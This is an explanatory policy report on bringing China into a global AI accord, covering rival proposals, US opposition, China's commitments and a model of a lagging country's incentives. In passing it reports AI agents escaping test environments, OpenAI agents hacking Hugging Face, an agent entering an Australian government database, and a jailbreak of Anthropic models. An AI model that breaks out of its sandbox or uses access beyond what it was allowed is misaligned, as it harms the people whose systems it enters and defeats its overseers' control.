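# Including China in a global AI accord, and the risk of a split into rival blocs

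## The proposed AI accords and the question of who belongs

An AI accord is an agreement between states, legally binding or not, on rules for developing or using advanced artificial intelligence. Interest in one rose sharply in 2026, after AI systems from several companies broke out of their developers' test environments. In the best-known case, in July, a swarm of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) built by the US company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. In September, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the UN General Assembly's annual debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

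Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. Governments and these companies made several proposals for an accord during the year, which differ most over whether to include China.

### What an accord could regulate

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Because the frontier moves, a rule about it needs something to measure, and lawmakers have mostly chosen compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is roughly six times the number of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore take 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the 10²⁵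 operations at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk", but below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's frontier AI law of 2025. The measure is crude because developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a threshold that covers the right models one year may miss equally capable models the next.

The main advantage of using compute is that it requires hardware a government can count. An advanced AI chip of 2023 could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At the practical rate, training the hypothetical model would take 20,000 chips nearly three months. Nvidia in the United States designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. This narrow supply chain makes export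 controls more effective. These are national rules that forbid the sale of listed technology to certain countries or buyers, or require a licence for it. The United States has applied them to advanced chips for China since October 2022.

A trained model is a file of parameters, also called weights. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers and sells access can monitor customers, turn them away or shut the model down. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone can download and run it, and nobody can recall it.

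An accord could apply at any stage from the sale of chips to the use of finished models. It could cap the size or capability of training runs, or require tests before release, such as whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It could restrict who gets access to a model and whether its developer may publish the weights. It could also govern the chip trade or military use, where the usual dispute is over weapons that can kill without a human decision. Who should belong depends on what the accord covers. A chip agreement directed at a rival works by excluding that rival. Common tests become more useful as more states recognise them, and a cap on training that leaves out one capable developer gives that developer the chance to catch up or pull ahead.

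### The Évian proposals

On 17 June 2026 about a dozen technology executives joined the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) for a closed-door lunch at Évian-les-Bains in France. Much of what is publicly known about the lunch comes from anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and a former chair of the Financial Stability Board, agreed that the United States could lead one.

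Amodei went furthest on membership. He wanted the countries present to cooperate on structured access to frontier models and on trade in chips and critical components, with China excluded from that trade. Quartz described the same item more narrowly, as coordinated limits on chip exports to China, which countries could impose without forming a closed market among themselves. Neither outlet quoted him on the point, and it is uncertain how far he meant to go. On the broader reading, his coalition would be the start of a bloc-based regime, a set of AI rules and access rights shared by one group of states and closed to its rivals.

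Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would ideally work with "the international democratic community", as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). That community would exclude China, though he did not name it there. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". Brookings took this as a commercial concern, because a company that sells everywhere would rather not face different rules in each country. Out of context, the phrase sounds like a warning against rival blocs, but that reading would fit poorly with his chip proposal.

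Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked for an international forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks, and give nations a place to cooperate. In the part of its briefing that reporters quoted, OpenAI neither excluded nor invited China. This would be the easiest of the three proposals to open to Beijing, because testing standards do not require anyone to share chips or models. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, stressed that the other leaders accepted a leading role for Washington in setting AI standards.

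The lunch produced no commitments. The G7 Research Group, at the University of Toronto, judged that the G7 had made itself the primary forum for coordination between advanced economies and the most powerful AI companies, in a framework with no place for China. It also judged that the Évian summit had not settled the G7's claim to universal legitimacy. Quartz reported that on the day of the lunch, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for an AI cooperation organisation open to all countries. A month later, China and its partners founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai.

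### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The next proposal came from governments, most of them without a frontier developer of their own. On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which he and the Norwegian prime minister had initiated. Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it at launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Spain, Canada and Australia, as well as Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number of countries at 21 in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

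The signatories asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Their most ambitious request was for UN member states to create an international institution that could set standards, enable verification (how parties check that others keep an agreement), and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

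On the last point, signatories agree only to "explore". The text contains no threshold or date, and its signatories did not ask for a slowdown, as The Straits Times observed in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. A government could sign it without changing anything it does. But it is more open to new signatories than any other proposal made that year, since the leader of any country may still endorse it. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, explained his signature by saying that the risks cross borders, so safeguards need cooperation, and that states must keep looking for practical ways to bring more countries in.

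Neither the United States nor China signed, and *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) also lists Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. Not signing meant different things for different countries. Two days later, France convened a Security Council meeting on frontier AI, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that states must now regulate AI as they had once regulated the atom. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised there to seek a single set of global standards when the United Kingdom leads the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports both statements. But Mistral has its headquarters in Paris and Google DeepMind in London, and without France and Britain the signatories had little direct authority over frontier developers. The Netherlands is an exception,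 because ASML gives the Dutch government leverage over chip supply that most larger countries lack.

### The United States and global rules

The US government has opposed global rules for AI for more than a year, in similar terms each time. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy. The Lexington Institute praised the speech in *Kratsios On AI*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, made the economic case in June at a summit of Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains. He argued that governments should treat AI first as an opportunity and only then as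 something to restrict, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Before the G20 summit planned for Miami in December, a White House official said that Washington would press the other members to create no new oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026).

Kratsios gave the fullest version of the argument to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He did not object to international dialogue unless it turned into governance. He said American legislators would regulate for Americans, and other countries' legislators should do the same for their own people. He added that the government already worked with the leading companies on testing and could apply existing law to harmful uses. The day before, President Donald Trump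 had told the General Assembly that the United States led China "by a lot" and intended to stay ahead. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* covers both speeches in some detail.

The first argument is about sovereignty, and holds that rules should come from people whom voters can remove. This is a serious point about who should write the rules, but it does not address harm that crosses borders. The Center on International Cooperation noted that, on the day Kratsios spoke, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia's parliament can legislate for Australians, but it has no say over how an American company trains and tests its agents. The second argument is about the race with China. It has force against any limit that would bind only American companies, and some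 force against a cap for everyone, since the leading country has more to lose from one. It has much less force against common tests or shared incident reports, which put the leader at little disadvantage.

The administration is willing to control AI itself but objects to sharing that control with other governments. On 12 June, five days before Évian, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). The Next Web reported that Anthropic complied by disabling both models worldwide. Anthropic could do this because it had never published the models' weights.

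The White House chose a voluntary document for US companies. On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The name uses the administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence", which Trump told agencies to abbreviate as SI. Hindustan Times, in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, described the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the rest. The document is not legally enforceable, though the signatories left open that lawmakers might adopt the measures later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the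 terms as "Police yourselves".

Trump's accord is a pact between one government and six companies, not an agreement between states. Its contents overlap with the Call's. Both documents include outside evaluators and address the danger that AI systems will break into other people's computers. The Call's signatories want testing to be mandatory and verifiable by a future international body, while Trump's accord lets each company choose its auditor and decide the consequences of a bad audit.

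Trump repeated his refusal at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. He called AI "almost completely good", conceded that it had "some bad elements", and said that his country opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He has previously said that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News in *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The administration is evidently willing to sign international texts on AI when they concern supply and security among partners.

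### With China or without it

An accord that covers frontier AI therefore needs the consent of both the United States and China. In public, Beijing has been more welcoming than Washington. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "a petty us-vs.-them clique in the tech sector" that would force other countries to take sides. He also recommended open-source models, which the Associated Press described as China's approach. At a meeting in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called on the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. But China's account of that meeting includes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes pointed out in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China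 Safety Coordination* (2026).

These statements are weaker evidence of China's willingness to accept global rules than they seem. While the United States refuses every global rule, China can speak in favour of such rules without anyone asking it to accept a particular one. China did not sign the Call either, although the Call has the UN setting that Chinese diplomats ask for. China's willingness is mostly untested, and only a concrete offer would test it.

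A group of states that went ahead without China could agree faster, and if it included the United States it would hold most of the supply of advanced chips. Its rules might also reach outsiders through the market. Brookings cites the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that ignores those standards risks being blacklisted in the financial markets. Likewise, a Chinese company that wanted to sell AI services in the group's markets could have to pass the group's tests. This pressure is weaker than it is on banks, because a bank needs partners abroad to move money, whereas an open-weight model can spread through downloads even if its developer has no foreign customers. And if the group's rules slowed its own companies, a frontier developer in China would remain free to do whatever they had given up, which the companies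 would surely point out to their governments.

Waiting for China could make an accord weak or late. A text that both powers would sign at once might contain little more than the principle that humans should stay in control of AI, which Xi and the signatories of the Call already express in nearly the same terms. A stronger text would take time. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic explosion, and AI developers now release new frontier models every few months. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, told the Security Council that AI beyond human control was a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). If he is right, a partial accord would contain only part of the danger, but a complete accord would not help if it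 came too late.

The same reasoning applies to the United States, which, like China, is not currently part of the Call. It applies with more force if US companies really are ahead, because an accord that bound China but not the United States would then leave out the leading developers.

### From the iron curtain to the "Silicon Curtain"

People who worry about an AI accord limited to one group of countries often compare the result to the iron curtain. The phrase originally meant a metal curtain that kept a fire on a theatre's stage from reaching the audience, and writers were applying it to Soviet Russia by about 1920. Winston Churchill, then out of office, made it famous on 5 March 1946 in a speech in Fulton, Missouri, with President Harry Truman present. He said that "an iron curtain has descended across the Continent" from the Baltic to the Adriatic, and that the old capitals of central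 and eastern Europe lay behind it under growing control from Moscow. Churchill was describing political control, and the economic and technical division hardened later. In 1949 the Soviet Union and its allies formed Comecon to organise their trade, and Western states set up CoCom, a committee that kept strategic goods from reaching the Soviet bloc.

The Iron Curtain comparison returned during the trade conflict between Washington and Beijing. Henry Paulson, a former US treasury secretary, warned in 2018 of an "economic iron curtain". The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought the phrase "Silicon Curtain", which refers to the material in computer chips, to a wide readership in his book *Nexus* (2024). He used it to describe a world in which the side of the curtain a person lives on determines what code runs on their phone and where their data goes. Harari also used it for a division between all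 humans and the AI systems that rule them, but people debating an accord nearly always mean the first sense.

The phrase is more useful for describing how far the two sides have separated in chips, models, standards and safety information than for describing any quarrel over technology. Chips have separated if each side designs, makes and programs its own processors and can no longer buy or use the other's. The separation in models would be complete if neither side's companies or researchers could lawfully use what the other builds. Standards have separated if a model that passes one bloc's safety tests must start again from nothing in the other, or if the two sets of tests measure different dangers. A split in safety information would do the most harm. For example, a laboratory in one bloc might find that its agents could escape a common kind of test environment, and laboratories in the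 other might learn of this only when it happened to them.

These four can separate at different speeds. Export controls have been separating chip supplies since 2022, while open-weight models can still be downloaded across the border. Even enemies who trade almost nothing can share information about dangers. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, while CoCom's embargo was fully in force. With the chip controls still in place, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents.

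## Which limits on AI Beijing has accepted, refused or left open

China has made few promises about AI to other governments. In 2024 it joined the United States in affirming that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 it agreed to set up the incident channel. At home it regulates AI companies in detail and can keep their products off the market. But it has not accepted any limit on how capable AI systems may become or how quickly companies may improve them, and it is not known to have offered to let foreign inspectors check what Chinese laboratories do.

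An accord could restrain AI development itself in two main ways. A capability ceiling forbids any party from building AI above a stated level, so a country that is behind could still catch up. A speed limit restricts how fast a party may advance, so a country that is behind would stay just as far behind if everyone obeyed it.

Chinese statements on these questions come from sources with very different authority. Xi and the ministries speak for the government. Communist Party newspapers and journals publish under the Party's supervision, but their editorials don't commit any ministry to anything. Scholars and the heads of state-backed laboratories often advise the government and speak more freely than officials. Companies make their own promises. The table covers only the government's words and actions, as of early December 2026.

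| Limit | What the government has said | What it has done | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | Agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should keep control | Has published no rule or procedure | Politically only, with no checks |
| Human control of major military decisions | Xi wants AI under human control; Washington says he agreed to more | Has published no text | No |
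| Bans on particular uses | Would ban a narrow class of autonomous weapons | Bans many kinds of AI content at home | At home only |
| Domestic testing and registration | AI must be secure and controllable | Requires assessment and filing before many public launches | Yes, under Chinese law |
| Incident reporting | Agreed with the United States to set up a channel | Requires reports of serious cybersecurity incidents | At home, in part |
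| Capability ceiling | Warns of loss of control but proposes no ceiling | Nothing known | No |
| Speed limit | Condemned "fear-mongering" without addressing pace | Promotes rapid adoption of AI | No |
| Foreign inspection | No known offer | Nothing known | No |

### Nuclear weapons and other military decisions

Joe Biden, then the US president, met Xi in Lima on 16 November 2024, during the APEC summit. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government included the nuclear commitment in its account of the meeting.

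The commitment covers little beyond the final decision. Suppose an AI system reads satellite data, reports incoming missiles and recommends a strike, and a president with ten minutes to decide follows the recommendation. A human has made the decision, but the software may in effect have determined it. Biden and Xi did not say whether AI may be used for early warning or targeting. They also did not agree on a way to check each other's command systems, which are among each country's most closely held secrets.

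Beijing probably gave up little by making the promise. The United States, Britain and France had already made it on their own, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to follow. China has also pledged since its first nuclear test, in 1964, never to use nuclear weapons first, so a quick automatic launch would serve none of its declared plans. Still, a country that expects to fire only after an attack might want a machine to retaliate if its leaders were dead. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, Perimeter, for that case. The Lima statement is at odds with a fully automatic version, so it does set some limit.

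Accounts differ on whether Xi made a broader commitment two years later, when he met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to *Trump on superintelligence* by the blogger jacquesthibs (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave more detail in a CNBC interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

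Bessent described the understanding in three ways that are not equivalent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing one target, while the last would cover only the start of a campaign, so software could make every decision after that.

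The Chinese account contains none of this. On AI, the state news agency Xinhua reported only Xi's general appeal for coordination on safety risks and for human control (quoted in Global Times, 2026). That appeal is a proposal by Xi rather than an agreement between the two men, and it does not mention the armed forces. Bessent may have been describing a real exchange that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have turned a general remark into a specific promise. The two accounts do not contradict each other, but they differ importantly from those of 2024, when both governments' public statements contained the same commitment.

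No agreed text has appeared. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They would still have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do. If an officer has one minute to approve 200 targets compiled by software, a human is "involved" under any of Bessent's wordings. For now, the Shenzhen understanding is an American report of an oral agreement, and it would be unwise to build an accord on it before Beijing confirms the wording.

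### Bans on particular uses

China has expressed support for a ban on autonomous weapons, but the ban it describes would prohibit very little. In 2018 its diplomats said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. At UN talks in Geneva in 2022, they described unacceptable weapons as lethal, able to carry out their whole task without human control, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in killing, and able to learn by themselves beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, a drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would be allowed, and the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want.

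Beijing has also declined to support broader texts. It abstained in December 2023 when 152 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the UN secretary-general to collect views. In September 2024 it did not endorse the "blueprint for action" on military AI that about 60 countries supported at a conference in Seoul. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University, has suggested that military AI could be common ground for China and the United States, according to the South China Morning Post, but his suggestion has not led the government to adopt a specific ban.

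Within China, by contrast, there are many enforceable bans on what AI may produce. AI service providers must not generate content that incites subversion of the state, for example, and rules from 2023 forbid using deepfakes to spread false news. These bans match the fears that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described in a September 2026 article. According to NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes*, his main concern was that "hostile forces" could use fabricated text and images to spread political rumours and divide society. An accord banning AI help with biological weapons, for example, would be a different kind of rule, though nothing in the domestic bans conflicts with it.

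### Testing, registration and the rules at home

China's main binding AI rules, which cover generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. This requirement covers most general-purpose chatbots. A total of 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

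A technical standard of February 2024 set pass marks for the assessment. The company must assemble at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. People then judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse but no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

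The 31 risks include political content, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrecy and violations of personal rights, but not an AI system escaping its developer's control. The 2023 measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and run it internally without being subject to the measures. In the year's worst incident, the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were running in an internal evaluation, so the measures would not have covered a Chinese equivalent.

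Chinese regulators have begun to address the risk of losing control of AI. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents that lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Under the policy, developers must improve their ability to detect improper behaviour by an agent, intervene, block it and recover afterwards, and users should keep the final say over decisions. In September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that break out of test environments and attack real systems. The government is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, told CNA would be the world's first.

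The AI Safety Governance Framework contains the government's most dramatic language, but it is guidance, not law. The first edition, published in September 2024 under the CAC's direction, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, develop self-awareness and seek power. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and warned that AI could "pose risks of competing with humanity for control", as quoted in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). It also made preventing loss of control a governance principle. The September 2026 edition added warnings about AI's growing ability to deceive people and to act in the physical world.

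Other rules are broader and harder to assess. Zeng Yi, a Chinese scholar who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, cites trial measures on ethics review from April 2026 as proof that China puts its principles into practice. Zeng (2026), in *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, also mentions a series of guidelines that cover models from research to application. He was writing to praise the system, and the effect of the measures depends largely on how strictly reviewers apply them.

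China still has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council, its cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out in 2025. In May 2026 Beijing confirmed that it was speeding up work on a law that would build on its existing rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, according to Free Press Journal. The law's relevance to an accord depends mainly on whether it covers training and internal use. Existing rules mostly concern what the public sees, so a law that only combined them would leave training and internal use largely unregulated.

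### Incident reporting

The incident channel with Washington has no known procedure. A few days after the September summit, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with the United States an "important pathway". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he also wanted the UN to have a central role. Washington expected the first talks in November. By early December, the status of both the dialogue and the channel was unclear, and Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen.

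Neither the US nor China can warn the other about an AI incident that its own companies have concealed. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, made this point in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, saying that both countries would first need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government notifies the other.

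China has part of such a system. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents. Most have four hours to do so, and operators of critical infrastructure have one. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's network, the hospital would probably have to report it. But if a laboratory's agent escaped, did no visible damage and was brought back under control, the laboratory might have no clear duty to tell anyone, even though other laboratories could learn the most from this sort of near miss. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wants China and the United States to align their definitions of an AI accident and has called for mandatory incident reporting. Mandatory reporting is the easiest proposal on this list for Beijing to adopt, because it would give the state more information about its own companies whether or not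 Washington did the same.

### Ceilings and speed limits

The Foreign Ministry's best-known reply on slowing down AI does not mention speed or say whether China would accept a slower pace if the terms were equal. On 12 September Amodei published an essay that called for both deliberate pacing of frontier AI and continued limits on chip sales to China. When a journalist asked Guo about it two days later, he answered that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance, and that all parties should promote the open and inclusive development of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) presents this as a response to the calls for a slowdown. Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) presents it as a response to the proposed curbs on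 China. Both readings are fair, since the essay made both proposals.

State newspapers were harsher and more specific. China Daily described the American executives' appeals as a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and said a global safety framework that excluded China was "not quite global". An editorial in Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". Yet the editorial implicitly accepted that the danger is real, because it argued that shutting China out would raise the risk of losing control of AI. Both papers objected to who would write the rules and whom the rules would hold back. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, similarly concludes that Beijing wants an equal seat where countries set standards.

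The clearest refusals came from advisers at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December. Two days earlier, Amodei and Altman had published new essays, and Amodei had used his to call for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human help. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as opposing restrictions that hinder development "because of one concern or another". Gong told the forum that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests.

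Both men nevertheless left room for limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Aviation regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers and can ground every plane of one model after a crash, so his comparison allows for extensive mandatory regulation.

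Gao's exception could justify broader limits than he seemed to intend. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, a rule that applies only once a system has rewritten its goals would come too late. Regulators would need warning signs during training and the power to stop a run when those signs appeared. That would in effect limit capability based on dangerous behaviour, without capping computing power or slowing AI development in general.

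Liu Chong has proposed something close to this. He works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. In an article, he proposes that China and the United States define together when developers should slow or halt training. Unlike a permanent speed limit, his approach would not require anyone to slow down until a model met conditions that Beijing had helped to write. His employer's connections suggest that he can raise the idea without offending the security services, but they do not make it government policy. Chen, the minister of state security, did not mention the American calls to slow down in his own article that September.

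China already has the technical groundwork for such a rule. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI published a voluntary *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with two kinds of threshold. If a model crosses a "yellow line", an early warning, its developer should strengthen protections and restrict deployment. If it crosses a "red line", which marks an intolerable risk, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. When the laboratory tested recent models that year, it found that some had crossed a yellow line but none had crossed a red one. Those results are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

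Chinese companies have made promises too. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's severe risks below a threshold. Seventeen Chinese firms signed a domestic set of safety commitments later that year. But Zhipu now wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", as jacquesthibs reports. Nobody in China has yet had to decide, with legal effect, whether a self-training model would exceed its "original design limits" in Gao's sense.

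In mid-November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival during an "intelligence explosion". Matt Sheehan, an American analyst of Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view. Still, it makes extinction risk harder to dismiss as a purely American worry.

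### Foreign inspection

CNA notes that China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, even Chinese ones. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. Chinese authorities oversee all of these, so a foreign government could learn whether a Chinese company had complied only if Beijing chose to tell it.

Whether China would accept foreign inspections of AI is largely untested, because no government is known to have proposed a concrete plan to Beijing. China has admitted foreign inspectors to chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspections of AI laboratories would be harder to agree on, since an inspector who sees how a company trains a model may learn commercially valuable information.

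Foreign testers can check any Chinese open-weight model without permission, because they can download its weights. In the summer of 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the limits of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, and researchers published the result. But testers cannot see earlier versions, the training process or models that a company keeps for itself, and by the time they find a problem, the model is already available to everyone else.

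### Whether the safety language costs Beijing anything

A sceptic could say that Beijing risks little with most of this diplomacy, since Washington's refusals spare it from having to accept any particular rule. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control* reports that Li Qiang, the premier, warned in 2026 that the world risked "losing control" of frontier technology if governments regulated too slowly. In July Xi said that AI must always remain under human control and that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept", which Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026) reports as parts of one point. Mint took the remark on national security as a criticism of American chip controls, and it certainly suits Beijing to make safety and access to chips part of the same appeal.

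The domestic record is the best evidence that Beijing cares about more than appearances. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules, even as American competitors gained users. Baidu presented Ernie Bot in March but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. A government that cared only about appearances would have had no reason to hold back its own industry. The rules still require companies to spend money on tests and filings.

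But those burdens mainly served to control public speech. Regulators also eased the rules before finishing them. The first draft, in April 2023, would have required AI output to be true and accurate. The final text called for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and added the exemption for services not offered to the public. The government has since pushed to bring AI into every industry. It has accepted delays in AI development to protect political control, but not yet to reduce the dangers described in its own safety framework.

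Domestic rules are also a poor substitute for an international promise, because Beijing can change them without other countries' consent. But they show that China could carry out an accord if it signed one. It already has a register of AI services, a regulator that companies obey, and experience of holding products back until they pass a test. Extending this system to cover training inside laboratories would be a large step, but easier than building a system from nothing.

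The mandatory standard for agents will be a better test of Beijing's intentions than another speech. If developers must show that an agent cannot escape its test environment, and agents that fail are kept off the market, Chinese companies will bear a cost to prevent loss of control. If the standard covers only data protection and user consent, the government's most serious warnings will still have no legal force in China.

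## Why a country that is behind resists limits, and what has moved China before

Chinese officials and state newspapers accept that AI is dangerous but object to rules that would hold China back. Any country that is behind in a race has reason to object to such rules, whatever its politics. An accord offers it more safety but less chance to catch up, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the terms.

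### The follower's choice

A follower gains from an accord if

(p₀ − p₁) × L + B > q × V

Here p₀ is the risk of an AI disaster without the accord, and p₁ is the risk with it. L is the follower's loss in a disaster, and B is any benefit it receives for joining. The chance of catching up that it gives up by joining is q, and V is the value of catching up.

Suppose, for illustration, that an accord would cut the risk of disaster from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and that the follower values its loss in a disaster at 500. The extra safety is worth 0.06 × 500 = 30. If joining means giving up a 30 per cent chance of parity with the leader, and parity is worth 100, the follower loses 0.30 × 100 = 30. The gain equals the loss, so the follower has no reason to prefer joining or staying out.

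Small changes in these figures can change the follower's decision. A benefit worth 10, such as technology the follower could not otherwise buy, makes the accord worth 40 against a cost of 30, so the follower should join. But if its advisers think the present risk is only 5 per cent and would fall to 2, the extra safety is worth 15. The accord is then worth only 25 even with the benefit, and the follower should stay out. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows how high it would put the risk, so foreign governments cannot tell how large a benefit they would have to offer.

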